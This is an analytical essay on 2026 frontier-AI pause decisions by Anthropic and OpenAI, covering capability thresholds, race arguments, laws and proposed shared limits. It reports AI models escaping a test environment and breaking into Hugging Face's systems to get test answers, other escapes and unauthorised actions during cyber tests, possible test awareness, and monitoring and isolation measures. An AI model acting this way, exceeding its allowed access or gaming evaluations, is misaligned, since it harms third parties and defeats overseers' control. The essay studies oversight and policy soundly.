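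The gap may be deliberate. Anthropic's policy covers the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a wave of computer break-ins could be very expensive without being either. But the policy then had no trigger for the danger that most affected how Anthropic released its strongest model, so nobody could have predicted the decision by reading the policy. Someone applying OpenAI's framework might have predicted it, because Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview is close to one of the two conditions for OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

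The restriction applied to release and barely slowed development. Before wide internal use, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such review. Staff began using the model on 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced its old policy. Anthropic later developed a successor and released it in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

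### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. To measure their maximum capability, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and left off the safeguards it uses in its products. The models had no direct internet access, but they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

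The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and a more capable research prototype, which the company deactivated afterwards. Astra was not among them. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using in its products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident, but they were not in place during the test in which it occurred. OpenAI had promised in its framework to maintain suitable security while developing a High model, and in this case the security failed.

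OpenAI first responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while staff strengthened the isolation and monitoring of the research systems. The pause covered reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies".

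OpenAI has given inconsistent reasons for the pause. In August, according to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underscored their urgency. In September, it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems. The dates fit the September account better. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by 4 August. OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August. Early test results may already have worried staff when the pause began, but OpenAI had not yet announced that any model might be Critical.

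### The finding about Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a large number of "hardened real-world critical systems".
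- Starting from only a general goal, it is able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

"Hardened" means set up to resist attack. The definition doesn't specify how hardened a target must be, which matters for judging the July incident. OpenAI's models had devised and carried out an attack on another company to get a test answer, which sounds much like the second condition. Yet on 7 August OpenAI still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High. That is defensible if Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or if the prototype did the hardest parts, but outsiders can't tell from the wording alone.

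OpenAI halted all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet a stricter security standard. The new requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune described the framework as committing OpenAI to pause at the Critical threshold.

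OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical capability, so work that already had these safeguards could continue. This requirement may not have applied on 7 August, when OpenAI had only failed to rule out that capability. OpenAI acted as though the requirement applied, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to meet the new standard. OpenAI reported that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

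The new monitoring includes an if-then rule. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and requires a decision within minutes instead of weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
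| July | Stopped advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The incident |
| Probably by 4 August | Began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Mainly the incident |
| 7 August | Halted Astra work below the new security standard; began monitoring all use of Astra with tools | The capability finding |
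| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold | Both, by its own account |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | More tests of the model and its safeguards |

### From the Critical rating to release

By September OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections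 and gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

These results come close to the first condition for a Critical rating, although the condition still doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Unlike the biology tests discussed earlier, they also show the model doing the dangerous task itself, because a tester can safely let it attack a real browser on an isolated computer. This is probably why OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from failing to rule the capability out to declaring it present.

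OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In its tests of attempts to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited help with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still not be enough, because if each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.915^8 = 0.51). OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including classifiers, stricter treatment of risky accounts and later checks for misuse.

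OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave as the models had in July. It gave Astra the hardest tasks from the same set of exercises, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is extremely rare. Even after 100 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

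On 1 September, 25 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model that autumn as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then extend access to more defenders. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold when it published the rating.

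The British government's AI Security Institute later tested Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports the results, published on 1 December:

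| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Completed 11 runs; an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version | Completed all 12 runs |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78 percent on this network, with 95 percent confidence. The difference between Sol and both versions of Astra supports OpenAI's decision to put Sol in a different tier from Astra.

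The institute's task was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore support the capability finding but don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release.

### Did OpenAI act too late?

Critics at the time focused as much on the scope of OpenAI's response as on its timing. eWeek described a capability curve that "outran its own detection systems", which implies that OpenAI should have improved those systems earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) questioned whether a temporary pause would be enough. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem had apparently lasted longer and spread further than they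 first thought.

OpenAI's own account supports the charge that it acted late. Before the incident, it mainly monitored models in internal use and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It announced better protection for model weights on 7 August, when Astra already existed, which would have been too late under Karnofsky's example commitment. OpenAI's framework is less explicit about when safeguards must be ready, but thieves could still have stolen Astra before anyone knew how capable it was.

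OpenAI reached its conclusion from the test results one night and announced the halt the next day. A faster response would hardly have helped, but earlier testing or a larger safety margin might have. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, was rated High. If one new model can move from High to possibly Critical, a developer needs to have the safeguards for Critical ready while its best model is still High.

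### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. He explained that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause lasts until the company improves them. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't give an end date or say how well the classifiers must perform.

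Johnson's headline gives six weeks as the length of the delay, but that is the length of the separate delay in pre-training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. The company may extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes Amodei's expectation that it will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

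Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Together, the three measures affected training, internal use and release, but each had its own reason and its own condition for ending.

Amodei denied that any safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the training delay. He attributed the release pause to the classifiers. That trigger differs from both of OpenAI's because it was a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. A company can discover such a weakness without newly testing its models' capabilities, for example when an outside hacker finds a better jailbreak.

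The connection to Anthropic's written policy is uncertain. Twenty days earlier, the company had told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold. But the policy commits Anthropic to a delay after such a finding only in two situations that depend on competitors, and Amodei's stated reasons fit neither situation.

A better candidate is the company's plan to "maintain or improve" its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. Releasing a stronger model without improving the classifiers to match could have violated that plan. However, the quoted passage does not mention the plan or specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers had failed to stop, so on the available evidence, the release pause was discretionary.

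Outside pressure may have influenced Anthropic's decision. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at the company's headquarters that day. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't easily see may force its decisions.

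Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence about what the delay cost, but it suggests that investors weren't alarmed. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which is harder to dismiss as publicity.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pre-training and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would probably produce a whistleblower. Anthropic could offer better evidence, such as a training schedule from before the decision and records of how it used its computers afterwards. Some outside evaluators might be able to check, because Anthropic has given METR and others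 similar access to its models to what its employees have.

### Comparing the cases

OpenAI's response needs two rows because the incident and the capability finding stopped different work. Anthropic's training delay also has its own row.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What ended it, or will | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Discretion, after tests of hacking ability | General release | No end date | Anthropic released a successor with safeguards | Outside groups tested the model; Anthropic alone decided on access |
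| OpenAI after Hugging Face | Incident | Some research use of advanced models; some reinforcement learning | Two weeks for the training; varied for other work | Better isolation and monitoring | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research worked on reviews of the incident, not the pause |
| OpenAI's Astra | Capability threshold that OpenAI could not rule out | Astra work below the security standard; release | 25 days until OpenAI approved the safeguards for release; longer for some research | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient | The AI Security Institute later confirmed strong hacking ability, but with safeguards off |
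| Anthropic's release pause | Discretion, because of inadequate classifiers | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better misuse classifiers | Known from Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic's training delay | Discretion, because of a new internal standard | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security and alignment by January | Known from Anthropic's own account |

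The Astra case is the best evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does. In February, Karnofsky had doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI stopped work on an important model and cited its framework as the reason. The significance of the slowdown is debatable, since some Astra work met the new standard and continued.

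The incident makes it harder to tell what effect the framework had. OpenAI might have halted the Astra work anyway, because it had just seen what less capable models could do. But some measures came only after the capability finding. After the incident, OpenAI required its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. That extension and the halt to Astra work that didn't meet the new standard are the steps most plausibly due to the threshold. A similar halt at a company that had not recently had an incident would be stronger evidence.

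Incidents don't reliably lead to pauses. Anthropic and Meta had also reported that their models escaped test environments, and Axios reported that the AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet when Anthropic delayed training in November, it denied that an incident was the reason. The response to OpenAI's July incident may have gone further because the incident was unusually serious and involved a well-known company that had disclosed the intrusion itself.

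Anthropic's decisions show that a company will sometimes restrict a valuable model when its policy doesn't require it to, but not how often this happens. Outsiders hear about the pauses that companies announce, but they have no list of the times a company had good reason to pause and went ahead. Three pauses in 2026 would be a good record if companies had good reason to pause four times that year, but a poor one if they had good reason to pause 30 times.

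None of these cases tested a long halt either. OpenAI approved Astra's safeguards within a month of its finding, and Anthropic initially planned to delay training for six weeks. Neither company had to decide whether to keep waiting for a year while competitors released better models.

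## Does a pause by one developer lower the risk?

A company deciding whether to wait for a year has to consider what its competitors will do in the meantime, which is the main reason Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Amodei applies the argument to countries too, saying that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

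But a pause may also change what competitors do. Amodei believes AI companies copy each other's good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though others can do it too. Mowshowitz thinks that if others can do it too, the case for staying ahead is weaker, because a leader also pushes everyone else to go faster.

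A pause might also prompt governments to write rules. GovAI argues that pausing would credibly signal that a company takes the risks seriously. If the company instead reported that the risk was too high but released the model anyway, the report would get less of a reaction.

A leading developer that slows down may also slow the companies behind it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) pointed out that Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones and could steal American algorithms. Less capable American models would give them less to copy. The paper is about a slowdown of the whole US industry, so one company's pause would have a smaller effect. Competitors might also feel less pressure to cut corners, or they might see a chance to overtake the leader and speed up.

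### When a pause helps

Suppose that whichever developer is ahead when AI becomes dangerous determines the risk of a catastrophe. The risk is 4 percent if a careful developer leads and 10 percent if a careless one does. The careful developer has a 60 percent chance of leading, so the overall risk is

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.4%.

If the careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards, the risk when it leads falls to 1 percent, but its chance of leading falls to *q*. The overall risk becomes

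*q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 10%,

which is below 6.4 percent only if *q* is above 40 percent. With a 50 percent chance of leading, the overall risk would fall to 5.5 percent. With a 30 percent chance, it would rise to 7.3 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk without a pause | The pause helps if the chance of leading stays above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.4% | 40% |
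| The pause cuts the developer's own risk only to 3% | 6.4% | 51% |
| A careless leader means a 30% risk | 14.4% | 54% |
| A careless leader means a 5% risk | 4.4% | 15% |
| The pause also leads careless developers to cut their risk from 10% to 8% | 6.4% | 23% |

The race argument is strongest when competitors are much more dangerous than the developer that pauses and the pause achieves little. Even a modest effect on competitors makes the argument much weaker.

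The longer a developer pauses, the more of its lead it loses. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that the top American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead, and a year-long pause would more than erase it. Short pauses to fix a particular weakness are therefore much easier to justify than long ones.

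The model assumes that only the leader can cause a catastrophe. That may be roughly right for an AI system that takes control from people, but a terrorist can use any AI model with enough biological capability and weak enough safeguards. If the two developers pose independent risks of 4 and 10 percent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.90, or 13.6 percent. Cutting the careful developer's risk from 4 to 1 percent lowers the total to 10.9 percent, whoever is ahead. The race argument is therefore weaker for misuse than for loss of control, although a careful leader could use its models to help defenders.

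The model also assumes that everyone knows which developer is careful. If two companies each put their own risk at 4 percent and the other's at 10 percent, both will see a reason to continue, but their estimates can't both be right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down.

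The model also leaves out timing. A developer that uses up its lead on an early pause won't have it later, when AI systems are more dangerous and a pause might reduce the risk by more. Nor does the model count the benefits that a delay postpones.

### Clauses about competitors

Several safety policies deal with the race by letting a developer relax its safeguards, or withhold them, when competitors don't match them.

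| Policy | When the clause applies | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Less careful competitors would otherwise get ahead | Continue past the point where it promised to stop | Exhaust other ways of stopping them; tell staff, the board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a competitor developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk; a public acknowledgement; safeguards still stronger than the competitor's, with information to support this |
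| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Not adopt some measures itself | None specified |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It neither has a clear lead nor knows that all relevant competitors are safe | Continue without meeting its recommendations for the industry | Report the risk; get approval from the board and the trust if competitors' risks are a major part of its case |

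METR's version requires the developer to disclose the most, because it has to tell the authorities that its work is dangerous. That could itself lead to regulation. OpenAI only has to acknowledge that it has changed its safeguards, but it needs firmer evidence about its competitor. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a competitor was merely about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI's applies only once the competitor has developed or released the model. Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest, because it doesn't specify which competitors count or whether the company would announce its decision.

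OpenAI's condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the competitor becomes more careless. If criminals can already get everything they need from another company's model, OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards without adding much risk. The requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's would then provide most of the protection. If several developers had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

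Anthropic's current policy makes continuing, rather than pausing, the default, so the company doesn't need a special clause to continue. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies continuing partly by pointing to other companies, it must publish a comparison with them, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Zinner reports that when Anthropic determined in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay seems likely to apply, because its competitors are so close behind that it would be hard to show either that none of them will soon have a comparable model or that all of them are safe.

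### What the law adds

Laws can reduce the pressure on developers to race if they bind every leading developer, and they can also give companies better information about each other. Current laws mostly require developers to publish their own rules and follow them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Companies that sign the code send theirs to the AI Office and publish a summary where needed |
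| Follow it | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Signatories promise to; the Act separately requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Who sets the threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer, for a list of risks in the code |
| Compulsory pause | Only if the developer's framework promises one | Only if the developer's framework promises one | The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

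Under SB 53, a published promise to pause has some legal force, but only while it remains in the developer's framework. The developer can remove it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that never promised to pause can't be fined for breaking such a promise. For a developer that did promise, a fine of $1 million would be small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model.

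New York came closer to setting a fixed limit. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version omitted the prohibition.

The EU goes furthest. Companies that sign its code of practice promise to set their own limit on acceptable systemic risk in advance, and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risk is within that limit. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the European market whether or not the company has signed the code, but this power doesn't cover training elsewhere.

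The American laws may also miss some of the most capable models, because they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. California counts later training such as fine-tuning towards the total, so some of these models might still be covered. For the rest, Anthropic would have no duty under these laws to apply its framework.

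Anthropic supported several of the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* concludes that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient". Anthropic wants Congress to override state law on frontier safety only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal.

### Proposals for a shared limit

If every leading developer had to stop at the same point, a careful one wouldn't lose its position by stopping. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training in their countries once AI came too close to escaping human control. A more detailed version from 2025 would require audits of models trained above a certain amount of computing power, and national AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.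 The treaty would be an if-then commitment between governments. It would apply to both sides of the race between the United States and China, which no company policy or American law can do, but each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

Amodei's proposals start with the United States. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His November essay proposed five principles for legislation, which, according to Parekh, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

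- Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
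- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment of a model unless safety and security had improved to match.

The last principle resembles what Hubinger wanted in 2023, a capability threshold with a legally enforced pause. Combined with the power to block training, this principle would take the final decision away from the developer. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that following the federal rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

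Anthropic has voluntarily started a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that, once AI is improving itself, extremely dangerous capabilities might be another six generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

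Anthropic is willing to wait less than a quarter as long on its own as it would under a law that also bound its competitors, which fits the race argument.

### OpenAI's perplexity limits

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. As an example, OpenAI said that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a training environment.

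OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. At one in three, its perplexity is 3, so a lower score means better prediction. Under a perplexity limit, no developer could go below a set score until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

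In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. Perplexity is also a single number that companies can compare if they measure it on the same text in the same way.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Amodei hopes for this kind of imitation, although publishing a graph is much easier than pausing. Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Developers take it before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to manipulate, and a limit on it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead.

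*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under such a limit. It compares open-weight models whose base versions had the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the best models would otherwise gain 10 points in a year, they would still gain about 5 under the limit. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. Developers might also improve their other methods faster once the limit was in place, so the limit would probably slow progress by about half at most.

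Like a compute threshold, a perplexity limit therefore gives an early warning but is only loosely related to danger. Pachocki would combine it with other measurements, which could cover some of what it misses. OpenAI suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes larger, practical omissions. OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

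Inspectors might instead check how companies use their computers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work and disclose how much goes to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. This would give a company much better evidence that its competitors were slowing down too.

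### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. The United States prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like one. Safety is a weak defence, as the Supreme Court showed in 1978 when it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that the ban protected the public from dangerous work.

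Companies could reduce their antitrust risk by each adopting a limit independently, as Pachocki suggests, but a court might still find that they had tacitly agreed. A government-imposed limit largely avoids this problem, and American law generally lets competitors lobby for one together.

### What would settle the disagreement

Anthropic's six-week training delay is a chance to measure how far a developer falls behind by pausing. If independent tests in mid-2027 show its models in about the same position relative to competitors as before, that will suggest a short pause sets a developer back little. If it has fallen further behind than six weeks of lost training would explain, the race argument will look stronger. One case won't be enough to settle the question, because a new technique or a large purchase of chips could also change the order. A dated public record of every leading developer's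 pauses and progress would allow better comparisons.

The same record would show how competitors respond. If other companies adopt waiting periods before any law requires them to, that would support Amodei's belief in the power of example. Faster releases by competitors while Anthropic waits would count against it. Evidence from governments would be harder to interpret, since a new law might follow a pause without being caused by it.

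The race argument also depends on competitors being substantially more dangerous than the company considering a pause. Outside evaluators could check this by running the same tests of safeguards, security and model behaviour at every leading developer. If the results were similar, it would matter little which developer was ahead, and one could pause at much less risk to the world. If one company were far worse than the rest, governments would have a strong reason to restrict that company first.
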